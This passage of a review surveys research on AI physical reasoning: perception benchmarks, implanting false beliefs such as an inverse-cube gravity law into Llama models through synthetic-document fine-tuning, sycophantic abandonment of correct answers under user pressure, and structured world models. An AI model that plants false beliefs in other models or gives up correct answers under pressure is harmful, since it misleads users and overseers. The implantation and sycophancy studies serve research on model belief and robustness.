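Li, Xiang and colleagues also tried leading the models through the calculation, starting with the measurements in pixels. This helped only three of the 21 models, and GPT-5.1's score fell to 27.7. They think many models could not make the intermediate measurements reliably, so each error carried into the next step. If so, the main problem was perception.

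### Predicting a billiard shot from one picture

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BilliardPhys-Bench*, removed some of the need for measurement. Each picture shows seven numbered balls on a table with marked axes. An arrow gives the cue ball's direction, and its speed appears in the corner. The prompt states the physics, including a formula for how far a ball rolls before friction stops it:

s = v² / 2μg

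Here v is the starting speed, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The model has to predict which balls and walls the cue ball will hit within one to five seconds, and where every ball will be at the end.

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 73.6 per cent. Accuracy generally fell as the time window lengthened. GPT-5.5 placed 87 per cent of balls correctly after one second but only somewhat more than 60 per cent after five. Longer windows allow more bounces, and an error in one bounce affects everything that follows. Some abilities declined less. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, still scored 90 per cent on wall collisions at five seconds. Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell as scenes became more complex, but every scene had seven balls on the same table, so their experiment did not test this separately.

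Several models predicted final positions well but missed the collisions. Claude Opus 4.7 got 78 per cent of positions right at one second but averaged only 20 per cent on collisions between balls. Wang and colleagues call the tendency to predict that nothing will happen "stasis bias". This bias could also inflate the position scores, because six of the seven balls start at rest and many never move. The collision scores are hard to interpret because roughly half the scenes contain no collision, so a model that always predicted none should score well above 20 per cent, unless the marking counted only real collisions.

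GPT-5.4 averaged 16 per cent on collisions between balls, while GPT-5.4-Pro, a version that reasons for longer, averaged 78 per cent using about eight times as many tokens. Both had the same pictures and the same formula, so the standard version's low score probably came more from too little calculation than from an inability to see the balls or from not knowing the physical law. No people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

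### Supplying the scene in words

Researchers can separate perception from knowledge more directly by replacing the picture with an exact description. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) did this with line drawings of chain reactions and tested some of the newest models. In each scene, someone pushes a ball that sets off at least three mechanisms, such as seesaws, pendulums and rows of dominoes. The model must predict which bystanders will be hit.

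Every scene is paired with a nearly identical one in which a small change to one measurement reverses the outcome for one person. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, and a stone counterweight sits on the other. If the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball outweighs it, the seesaw tips, and the spikes under the seesaw hit the person below, but if it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw does not tip.

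Giving models exact coordinates made little difference, which suggests that misreading the drawings did not cause most of their errors. Working from the drawings, three Claude 5.5 models were right about the person whose fate changes 57 to 59 per cent of the time. With coordinates, they were right 60 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Pointing out the deciding step helped one of the three substantially. But when Ferrara wrote out the deciding calculation, with the numbers it needed, accuracy from the drawings rose to between 82 and 91 per cent.

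The table shows how five models scored on the drawings of the same 124 scenes, in per cent correct. To get a pair right, a model had to predict everyone's fate in both scenes.

| Model | Person whose fate changes, no help | Same person, with calculation | Both scenes in a pair, no help | Both scenes, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72 | 82 | 34 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71 | 92 | 34 | 56 |
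| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69 | 85 | 24 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 91 | 13 | 50 |

These results count against perception as the main explanation, at least for the three Claude models that Ferrara tested with coordinates. But they do not show that the models lacked a physical law. Without the written-out calculation, which includes speeds that a still picture cannot show, a model might have chosen the wrong quantity, misjudged a speed or made an arithmetic error. Ferrara also did not test people, who might find it just as hard to tell by eye whether a slightly wider counterweight will stop a seesaw from tipping.

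### Why the evidence points both ways

Perception matters more in tests that use ordinary video. *TriPhysBench* (2026) scores observation, choice of formula and derivation separately. In one part of the test, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.90 out of 1 for choosing the formula but only 0.49 for observation and 0.63 for derivation. In *Quantitative Motion Memory* (2026), in which models compare people's movements across videos, supplying stored measurements raised accuracy from 49–93 per cent to 94–98 per cent. The task needs almost no physics, so the gain shows how much accuracy models lose through poor measurement alone.

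Newer models still have this weakness. According to *VideoACE* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered 43 per cent of questions that involved counting actions after one pass through a video, and 69 per cent with software that let it re-examine parts of the video. DominoBench's drawings have clean lines and a visible grid, which probably explains why perception mattered so little there.

Luo and colleagues also gave 12 models written captions of the conservation videos instead of pictures. For coins and straws, the models still mostly answered "the same". For liquid and playdough, they switched to saying that the amount had changed, and were right in only 1 to 4 per cent of the cases where it had not. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence of a deficit in physical reasoning, although elsewhere in the paper they attribute the failures to poor extraction of information from the frames. The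 captions cannot settle which explanation is right. Another vision-language model wrote them, and although people checked them, a model cannot work out the right answer from a caption that omits an added coin.

Models have more difficulty with questions that go beyond what is visible. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on animated clips of gears, leaking containers, hidden objects and other changing scenes. The questions progressed from what the clip shows to what would happen if something in it were different. Accuracy fell by up to 37 percentage points between the first kind of question and the last, and on the last kind eight models did little better than always choosing the same option. On a sample of all the questions, people scored 91.2 per cent and the best model 61.1 per cent. The gap may be smaller for the best commercial systems, because all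 11 models were openly available and had to answer immediately, with extended reasoning switched off where possible.

*SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that had located the relevant objects correctly. When asked what would happen if a tap partly hiding a soap bottle were removed, the models answered that the bottle would be fully visible, without checking whether anything else blocked it. One remedy is to have a program rebuild the scene and work out what follows, as *PhysMind* (2026) does, but the program still needs an accurate description of the scene.

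A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it needs such help. In DominoBench, four Claude models without hints made confident predictions about the person whose fate changes in 63 to 76 per cent of scenes, where "confident" means putting the probability of death at 80 per cent or more, or at 20 per cent or less. Those predictions were right only 59 to 63 per cent of the time.

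## How firmly do language models hold beliefs about physics?

A model can express high confidence in a claim and still drop it as soon as someone questions it. Researchers can measure how firmly a model holds a belief by trying to replace it with a false one. If the model has learned "gravity weakens with the square of distance" only as a stock sentence, further training should easily replace that sentence and change little else. If the model connects the law to other things it knows, training should either fail to instill the false version or also change what the model says about orbits, tides and satellites. In 2025, researchers trained a language model to use a false law of gravity in physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to look for mistakes.

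### Three ways to implant a falsehood

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim, they prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true.

The simplest method is prompting. Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to convince Llama of the claim, and the researchers used the most effective set. A second method edits the model's parameters directly, changing the link between a subject and a fact so that "the capital of France", for example, leads to "Rome". The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented news articles, textbook passages and research papers written as if the claim were true. The researchers used 40,000 of these documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop the model from raising the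 claim in unrelated conversations.

The researchers then measured belief depth, which is how far a model uses a claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents known truths. One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used it, the researchers asked it to write smart-oven software and to roughly estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how hot the ovens run. To challenge it, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They used probes to test the internal representation.

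After direct editing, the model mostly failed to apply the claim in related tasks. A prompted model did apply it, but often abandoned it when challenged. Only fine-tuning on documents produced beliefs that usually withstood challenges. The fine-tuned model also seemed to be doing more than pretending. An unaltered model told to pretend that a claim was true gave the false answer to simple questions, but did so much less often when also told to scrutinise its reasoning.

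### Blatant falsehoods are harder to implant

How well fine-tuning worked depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with. The last column of the table shows the results of a stricter probe test, for which the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of claim | Claims in main test | Example | Survives challenge? | Could a probe tell it was false? |
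|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | Usually | Never |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | For 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Depends on the claim | Yes |

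The researchers also measured the probability the unaltered model assigned to each false answer when the true answer was the only alternative. This probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success between claims on most measures.

Blatant claims also needed more varied documents. When the researchers replaced the 40,000 documents with 2,000 repeated many times, the share of answers that fitted one such claim, about an invented habit among programmers, fell from 80 to 50 per cent. In another experiment, they opened every document with a warning that its contents were false. The warnings weakened belief in blatant claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

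The probe results are harder to interpret, because a probe can separate implanted falsehoods from truths using something other than the model's disbelief. The synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising, and the probe seems to have relied partly on that. It also used a feature of the network that is active during hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone hit a baseball pitched at 90 per cent of the speed of light. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims partly as hypothetical.

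These results show that well-established knowledge is hard to displace, but they do not show that beliefs about physics are harder to displace than other well-established beliefs. The blatant claims include that New Zealand has a third main island and that Western intelligence agencies made up the Berlin Wall. The gravity claim is the only one about a law of motion. Beliefs about basic physics may still be especially hard to displace, because a false law of gravity conflicts with far more of a model's training data than a false claim about a golfer's career decision does.

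*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* seems to show the opposite. It describes Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on three blatant falsehoods. A probe then estimated how likely each model considered various related statements. Estimates that started near 0 or 1 moved more than those that started near 0.5, so extreme confidence did not make a belief stable. This may be partly because a probability near 1 can fall a long way but barely rise, though unrelated statements showed no such trend. The probe was also imprecise. Before any training on falsehoods, it assigned a 40 per cent probability to the claim that arithmetic gives different results in different places.

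A method that needs less compute has a similar weakness to the one Slocum and colleagues found. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim that appears in a special tag in its prompt. Under adversarial questioning, the model was least reliable at accepting claims that were blatantly false or about events after its training data ended.

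### What an inverse-cube law would do to the planets

Someone who consistently believed the false law of gravity would have to change many other beliefs. Suppose the Sun's pull on a planet of mass m at distance r is Km/r³, where K is a constant chosen so that Earth's year keeps its present length. On a circular orbit, this pull must equal the force needed to keep the planet turning:

mv² / r = Km / r³, so v = √K / r

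The time for one orbit is the circumference divided by the speed:

T = 2πr / v = 2πr² / √K

Under the false law, a planet's orbital period grows with the square of its distance from the Sun, so a planet four times as far out as Earth would take 16 years to complete an orbit. Under the true law, the period grows with the distance to the power of 1.5, so the planet takes eight years. Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far out as Earth, would take 27 years under the false law, but astronomers observe that it takes just under 12.

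The orbits would also be unstable. Let h be the planet's distance from the Sun multiplied by its sideways speed. This product stays constant, because gravity pulls only towards the Sun. The distance then changes according to

r̈ = (h² − K) / r³

where r̈ is the acceleration away from the Sun. The orbit is circular only if h² equals K exactly. If h² is slightly larger, r̈ is positive at every distance and nothing ever brings the planet back. If Earth sped up by 1 per cent, it would be about a third farther from the Sun after a year. If it slowed down by 1 per cent, it would fall into the Sun in less than 14 months. Under the true law, gravity weakens more slowly with distance, so it eventually pulls a planet back. The same 1 per cent increase in speed would take Earth only about 4 per cent farther out before it returned.

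A model that held this belief consistently would therefore have to explain why the planets are still in orbit. Slocum and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. They gave the model a detailed description of a false world, partly because a single false sentence would leave open whether the length of Earth's year changes or something else keeps it the same.

### Using one law and endorsing another

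After fine-tuning, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. According to Slocum and colleagues, the false belief even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Models fine-tuned on blatantly false claims also tended to reject them when shown full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely.

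The fine-tuning had evidently not erased the correct law of gravity, since the model must still have had some access to it to single out the false version. A request to find errors implies that there are some, which may partly explain why the model picked the most suspicious sentence. But the same request usually failed to expose the more plausible falsehoods.

Asking which law the model "really" believed is therefore misleading. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that even a successfully implanted belief may be role-play or depend on context. The gravity model's behavior clearly depends on context, and it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement for belief. An engineer who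 checked only whether the model could spot the false law would wrongly conclude that it was safe to use for calculations.

The tests also do not show how far the model had worked out the consequences of the false law. The judges checked whether an answer fitted the false world better than the true one, and giving such an answer is easier than deriving an orbit. Asking for the length of Jupiter's year would reveal more. An answer of 27 years would mean the model had applied the false law, while an answer of 12 would mean it had relied on memory or on the true law.

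More reasoning rarely changed an implanted belief. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, Slocum and colleagues encouraged the model to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position during that reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. These changes were usually towards the truth on blatantly false claims and away from it on plausible ones. The six claims tested did not include the one about gravity, and newer models may be better at checking their own beliefs.

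### Do unaltered models stand by correct claims?

*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models defend correct physics when a user disputes it. A model receives a student's correct solution to a problem in statics, the physics of structures at rest, and a question in which the student insists that the solution is wrong. Some models rejected correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. The models' ranking by resistance to this pressure also differed substantially from their ranking by skill at statics, so a high exam score is an incomplete guide to how firmly a model will defend correct physics.

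Models can differ widely on broader tests. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used general knowledge exam questions that each model answered correctly even with the options swapped. Researchers then pushed back without offering any argument or alternative answer. Gemma 2 9B changed 0.8 per cent of its answers, Mistral 7B 10.7 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 38.6 per cent. All three are small, older models, so these results are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

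A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix incorrect ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had enough space to finish their reasoning, they corrected themselves more often than they gave in. The two studies may disagree partly because *Not One Belief* concerns short factual answers, which leave a model little room to check anything.

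Plausible arguments mislead models more than bare disagreement does. In the probability exercises of *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the most disruptive misleading suggestions were wrong solutions that another model had produced. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the exercises but were highly vulnerable to these solutions, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. Documents can be just as persuasive. When Slocum and colleagues gave an unaltered model invented search results that supported a false claim, it often went along with the claim, even though it had previously known the truth. Search results influenced models more than instructions or user messages with the same content did.

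Less evidence exists on whether a model holds the same physical beliefs across languages. Slocum and colleagues implanted their claims using only English documents, but the fine-tuned model gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This suggests it did not store the claims separately for each language. Pressure from users can also change models' answers outside English. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), all three models sometimes adopted a false belief the user had stated, though the questions were not specifically about physics.

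Researchers could measure how stable a model's beliefs about physics are by giving it the same test in several languages. The Force Concept Inventory, which teachers use to measure how well students have learned Newtonian mechanics, would suit this purpose. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) counts 33 translations. Researchers would need to compare the model's answers to each question, because it could get the same total score in two languages while making different mistakes.

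Long conversations give a user more chances to talk a model out of a correct answer. In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues tried to persuade models over several turns to give up facts that they could state correctly. *Not One Belief* cites research showing that models perform worse on many tasks when a conversation runs over several turns. Pressure from earlier conversations can also carry over if a system remembers them. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests for this by supplying past chats as memory. In one of these chats, a user keeps insisting that conservation laws have nothing to do with the angles at which particles fly apart.

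### Students keep old beliefs too

People can also learn a correct law without losing an incompatible belief, as many of the students who misjudged the curved tube did. A student may apply Newton's laws correctly in an exam and still expect a moving object to stop as soon as nothing pushes it. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) cites two studies from the 1990s as evidence that misconceptions about force and motion are robust, and uses such misconceptions to test whether AI tutors give in to students.

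*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes research in which people who repeatedly read false statements, such as "ostriches can fly", became more likely to believe them, even when they knew better. Training a language model on 40,000 documents that repeat one falsehood is a much more extreme form of this repetition.

Students, however, start with the faulty intuition and learn the correct law later, whereas the gravity model learned the correct law before the false one. Yet in both cases the correct law tends to appear when the task calls for careful checking, and the false one when the task is simply to predict or calculate. Careful checking therefore does not always bring out the older belief, and the belief it does bring out may not guide behaviour the rest of the time.

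## Do built-in physics or learning by action make a model more reliable?

Built-in physics can keep a model's predictions stable over much longer periods than its training covered, and it helps the model handle changes its designers planned for. When something else changes, the same model can be badly wrong. Robots that plan with learned predictions have made progress since 2025, but they learn from watching as well as from acting, so their success rates don't show how much each kind of learning contributes.

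### Small errors and conserved energy

Many models predict motion one step at a time and use each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose such a model adds 0.1 per cent to a swinging weight's energy at every step. After n steps, the energy is

E = E₀ × 1.001ⁿ

where E₀ is the starting energy. After ten steps the energy is 1 per cent too high, which few viewers would notice. After 1,000 steps it is 2.7 times what it should be, and after 10,000 steps almost 22,000 times.

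A Hamiltonian network, a design that Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, prevents this kind of drift. Instead of predicting motion directly, the network learns a formula for the energy, H, in terms of position q and momentum p. Standard equations of mechanics then give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

It follows that the energy changes at the rate

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

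The two terms cancel no matter what formula the network has learned. If the formula is wrong, the network conserves the wrong quantity, and the motion may be stable but incorrect. The cancellation also assumes continuous time, but a computer simulates motion in small steps, so a poor stepping method can bring the drift back. A network that always conserves energy also can't describe friction, so later designs add terms for it.

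### What imposed structure guarantees

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, October 2026) investigated how much physics designers must supply before a model can learn the rest. Its models, with only about 9,000 parameters, predicted three simulated systems: charged particles on a ring, charged particles on a grid, and shallow water. The researchers supplied a cancellation like the one above, a restriction on the energy formula that keeps the system's state from growing without limit, and a port that can drain energy but not add it. The models learned the energy formula and the rate of energy loss from recorded motion.

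The strict guarantee covers only one simple measure of energy in the part of the system that the port drains, not the total energy. It also prevents the port from representing a system that gains energy through that channel.

The results went well beyond the guarantee. The researchers ran predictions on the ring for 50,000 steps, 100 times the length of the training examples. The structured model's energy typically drifted by about 1 per cent, and by 5 to 12 per cent in the worst cases. An unstructured network of the same size was off by a factor of more than 100 million. Another model had the restricted energy formula but learned separately how the particles affect the field and how the field affects the particles. The two effects did not quite match, so each cycle added a little energy, and the error grew to a factor of about 10,000.

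The researchers also specified how certain parameters, such as gravity, enter the equations:

rate of change = θ × g(state) + h(state)

Here θ is the parameter, and the model learns the functions g and h. If it learns them correctly, it can handle a new strength of gravity by changing θ alone. When the researchers raised gravity in the water simulation from 1.0 to 1.5, the structured model stayed as accurate, while a network without the structure failed completely.

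This only works for parameters that the designers have included. Suppose pressure depends on the square of the water's depth, and the exponent then changes from two to three. At a depth of 1.1, the square is 1.21 and the cube is 1.33. A model that has learned only the square can't adjust to this change because it has no setting for the exponent. Changing the exponent in the water simulation raised the error about a billionfold. On the ring, changing the width of the particles raised the error to 111 times its usual level, compared with 1.4 times for a control model that had the missing physics. On the grid, a similar change raised the error sevenfold.

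The models still make predictions after such changes, but the predictions are wrong, even though Wang and colleagues describe the models as "refusing" the changes. Designers can use the structure to work out in advance which changes a model can't handle. All of this evidence comes from simulations whose equations the researchers knew, so it does not show how well someone could choose the right structure for a kitchen or a road.

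### Putting an equation in the training loss

A looser method adds an equation to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, tried this with a video generator and five kinds of motion, including free fall, throws and sliding on a ramp. Acceleration is constant in all five, so the velocities in three successive frames satisfy

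vₜ₊₁ − 2vₜ + vₜ₋₁ = 0

Velocities of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second at equal time intervals fit constant acceleration, because 3 − (2 × 2) + 1 = 0. A separate program estimates the velocities in each generated video, and training penalises any departure from zero in this calculation.

However, a motionless object also satisfies the equation, and so does one that rises at a steadily increasing speed. With this penalty alone, the generator learned to make objects vanish, since nothing moves in an empty scene. A second penalty, which compares the objects' appearance with that in a simulated video, prevented this. With both penalties, five measures of accuracy improved by an average of 9.75 per cent in familiar settings, and by 8.6 per cent for heights, speeds and slopes outside the training range.

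These gains are modest and concern the same laws with new numbers. The equation would be wrong for a bouncing ball, whose velocity changes abruptly when it hits the floor.

### Separate objects and rebuilt scenes

Designers can also build in the idea that a scene consists of separate objects. PLATO, a model that Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, stored a separate code for each object and predicted how the codes would change. It did well on tests modelled on infant experiments, and much better than similar models that didn't represent objects separately. But the researchers had to supply outlines showing which pixels belonged to each object. V-JEPA later scored highly on simple tests of this kind without such outlines, although Xie and Alanwar's experiments suggest that a model can score highly without keeping track of hidden objects.

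*PhysMind* (August 2026) describes a system that turns a whole video into a simulation it can run again. Existing vision programs outline the objects, estimate their three-dimensional shapes and track their positions. The system then searches for the starting velocities, friction, bounciness and mass ratios that best reproduce the motion. In the rolling-ball example, a light ball of mass m arrives at 0.5 metres per second and bounces back at 0.25, while the heavy ball of mass M moves off at 0.25. Momentum is conserved, so

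0.5m = −0.25m + 0.25M

and M = 3m. The collision reveals the ratio of the masses, but not either mass by itself.

To answer a what-if question, PhysMind uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to issue commands that remove an object and rerun the simulation. The researchers tested PhysMind on CLEVRER, a collection of animated videos in which simple objects collide on a flat surface. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

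| Question | PhysMind | Gemini 3 Flash alone | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused this event? | 77.0 | 50.3 | 77.2 |
| What will happen next? | 67.0 | 42.7 | 85.7 |
| What if this object were removed? | 70.6 | 16.6 | 51.3 |

PhysMind had a large lead on what-if questions but did much worse than GPT-5.5 at predicting what would happen next. A model can often answer a prediction question by extending the motion it has seen, and rebuilding the scene introduces errors. In a sample of 100 videos, 92 per cent of PhysMind's errors arose while it was building the simulation. When the researchers gave the language model the rebuilt paths for the same videos but no way to rerun the simulation, its accuracy on what-if questions fell from 72 to 16 per cent, while its accuracy on prediction rose slightly.

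PhysMind calculates motion between collisions with exact formulas. Replacing these with step-by-step calculation reduced overall accuracy in the sample from 73 to 31 per cent. The benefits also depend on the scenes. On Physion++, where the answer depends on hidden properties such as friction and mass, PhysMind scored 59.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 58.1, while guessing would give about 50.

### Do physics rewards teach laws that the training left out?

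Developers can also train a video generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for physically accurate videos. The reward may come from measured motion, a trained judge or a latent predictor, according to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026). Other methods only choose among the generator's outputs. *SPAR* (2026), for example, uses a latent predictor to pick the best of three finished videos. This can improve what users see, but it doesn't change the generator, and the quality of the choice depends on the predictor's accuracy.

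In *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two parts of a system together. One part works out what should happen and rewrites the prompt, and the other generates the video. The reward compares each video with footage of what really happened. The system's score on Physics-IQ Verified rose from 34.8 to 48.3. The score was 42.0 when only the part that rewrites prompts was trained this way, and 39.3 when only the generator was.

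The reward used versions of the benchmark's own measurements, so some improvement was to be expected. Two other results are more informative. Ratings of the videos by a vision-language model not used in the reward rose from 31.7 to 61.4 out of 100. When the researchers used the system's internal activations to control a simulated robot, average success on two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell, rose from 14 to 41.5 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning without the reward reached only 22.5 per cent.

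Other gains shrank on broader tests. In *PhysRVG*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a video generator for matching the paths of real objects in collisions, pendulum swings, falls and rolling. At first the generator favoured simple straight paths and avoided collisions, so they gave extra weight to the frames around each impact. On their own test of the four motions, the overlap between generated and real objects was 0.64, against 0.27 for the next best system. On VideoPhy-2, which covers many more kinds of event, it led on physics by only 0.44 to 0.41.

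The size of a gain can also depend on which broad test researchers use. Shen and colleagues trained a generator, without a reward, to predict V-JEPA 2's summaries along with the video. Its physics results improved by 50.4 per cent on VideoPhy, 33.9 per cent on Physics-IQ and 2.6 per cent on VideoPhy-2.

There is fairly good evidence that gains extend to new speeds and slopes, but little evidence that they extend to new laws. To test this directly, researchers would have to reward a generator for obeying one law, such as free fall, and then test it on another, such as the conservation of momentum. Broad benchmarks are a poor substitute because they mix motions that resemble those in training with motions that don't.

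### What observation leaves open

Some researchers argue that no amount of watching can teach a model what its actions will do. For example, if people in the training videos use two hands mainly to push heavy boxes, which tend to move slowly, a model that only watches might conclude that using two hands slows a box down. A robot that chooses at random between one hand and two, whether a box is heavy or light, can learn the average effect of each choice.

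A proof in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), published in November, shows that one kind of question remains open even then. It asks what would have happened in a particular case if the action had been different and everything else the same. Imagine a boat that heads either north or east through a hidden current. Call the current u, and let it take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A boat heading north always drifts to position u on some scale. There are two possible worlds:

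- in the first, a boat heading east also drifts to u;
- in the second, a boat heading east drifts to 1 − u.

In both worlds, the final positions for each heading are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the records would look the same no matter how many trips they covered. Suppose a boat heads north and ends up at 0.9. Had it gone east, it would have reached 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. We can't tell from the records which world the boat is in, because no boat takes both headings through the same current.

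The argument depends on something being hidden. If every relevant fact is visible and the laws leave nothing to chance, as in an idealised game of billiards, the problem does not arise. Where something is hidden, a model needs an assumption from outside the data, and physics can supply one. If the action and the disturbance are separate forces and little time passes, the disturbance shifts the outcome by nearly the same amount whatever the action. A good estimate is then

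outcome heading east ≈ observed outcome + prediction for east − prediction for north

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will drift 10 metres if it heads north and 4 if it heads east. The boat heads north and drifts 12. The corrected estimate for east is 12 + 4 − 10, or 6 metres. On four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation that the models explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent, without further training. It can fail when objects collide, or when the disturbance changes the strength of the action itself, as a worn motor does.

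So the argument supports learning from action but also shows that action alone is not enough. It also supports some built-in physics, though far less than a full simulation.

### What robots have achieved

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) adapts its model to control robots by adding a predictor that takes the robot's actions into account. Given an image of the goal, the model predicts the results of many possible action sequences, and the robot starts the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scales this design up to 8 billion parameters and also tests π0.5, a controller that follows written instructions and does not plan in this way. The table gives percentage success rates on real robot arms.

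| Task | V-JEPA 2 with actions (June 2025) | RoboJEPA, largest model (October 2026) | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 65 (cup), 25 (box) | 67 | 5 |
| Lift | not tested | 50 | 0 |
| Pick and place | 80 (cup), 65 (box) | 27 | 53 |

The drop in pick-and-place scores from V-JEPA 2 to RoboJEPA does not mean that the newer model is worse, because V-JEPA 2 received images of intermediate goals, while RoboJEPA received only an image of the final result. V-JEPA 2's scores also come from only ten trials per task in each of two laboratories. π0.5 may have failed at lifting because its training data rarely included instructions to "lift" something.

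None of these results separates the effects of learning by action from those of learning by watching. RoboJEPA's encoder learned from video and stayed fixed while its predictor learned from 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions. People operating robots or existing controllers produced those recordings, so RoboJEPA did not learn from its own experiments. The system in *World Action Planner* (2026) comes closer to learning by experiment. After training on ten exploratory recordings, it succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts at one new task and 60 per cent at another.

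Videos of people can also teach a robot useful behaviour. In tests for *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a robot whose controller had trained on such videos tried again after a failed grasp, while two rival controllers did not open the gripper. The paper attributes this to repeated grasping in the videos, and suggests that the robot needed to learn when to try again rather than any new physics. In *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), starting from a pretrained predictor gave uneven results. In simulation, it raised the success rate from 46 to 66 per cent for moving an object from a cutting board to a pot, but lowered it from 78 to 64 per cent for putting a bottle in a cabinet.

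### The case for general learners

Hand-built physics covers only what someone has thought to include. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PhysRAG* that simulators obey their laws strictly but struggle with open-ended scenes and with phenomena such as heat. Learned models cover more, but it is harder to make them obey a precise constraint. If learned models keep improving as data and computing power grow, hand-built structure may become unnecessary for most purposes.

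RoboJEPA is the best evidence for this view. Its prediction error fell smoothly as training grew, and Zholus and colleagues could forecast the error of their two largest models from the smaller ones. In simulation, the first skill to appear was moving the arm, then moving it while holding an object, then avoiding an obstacle. Pushing an object appeared last, after about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, although a push counted as a success if the object merely moved towards its target. More computing power alone was not enough for the obstacle task, where smaller models often beat larger ones until the researchers used sharper images and trained the models on ten steps of their own predictions instead of two. This made errors build up more slowly, even though the models had no built-in law of energy.

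The generators that learned a pendulum's motion were also trained without a physics term. Transformers came closer to the law of gravity after changes to their inputs and context, rather than through a built-in force law. GPT-5.5's lead over PhysMind on prediction questions suggests the same conclusion.

The opposing evidence comes from tests on conditions absent from the training data. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the electric charge, their models with built-in structure predicted the new motion in all ten runs, while unstructured networks with up to 100 million parameters did not do so reliably. Every training example rotated in the same direction, so even a larger network had no examples of the reversal to learn from. Training on both signs might have solved the problem without built-in structure.

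It is uncertain whether developers can collect enough varied data for robots. Zholus and colleagues estimate that RoboJEPA is already close to the lowest error it can reach with its current data and training method. 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article on world models, quotes researchers who disagree about what should come next. Yu Kaicheng, who directs a world-model research centre at Westlake University, expects further scaling to bring a breakthrough. Zhang Lihua of Fudan University, whose company makes a physics engine, thinks the main obstacle is that models don't grasp physical laws deeply enough. Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University, who founded a video-generation company, thinks models need vast amounts of internet video to learn basic expectations, such as that objects don't vanish, and much scarcer robot data to learn whether a particular grip will slip.

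## Where has a gap in physical knowledge mattered for safety?

An AI system can fail to perceive a hazard, fail to predict what the hazard will do, or fail to act on what it has perceived, and more training of the same kind does not fix all three. In recent cases, a driverless car detected flood water and drove into it, and a weather model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones forecast much weaker storms than the ones that came. Language models controlling a robot also rarely refused instructions that could have started a fire.

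### A flooded road in San Antonio

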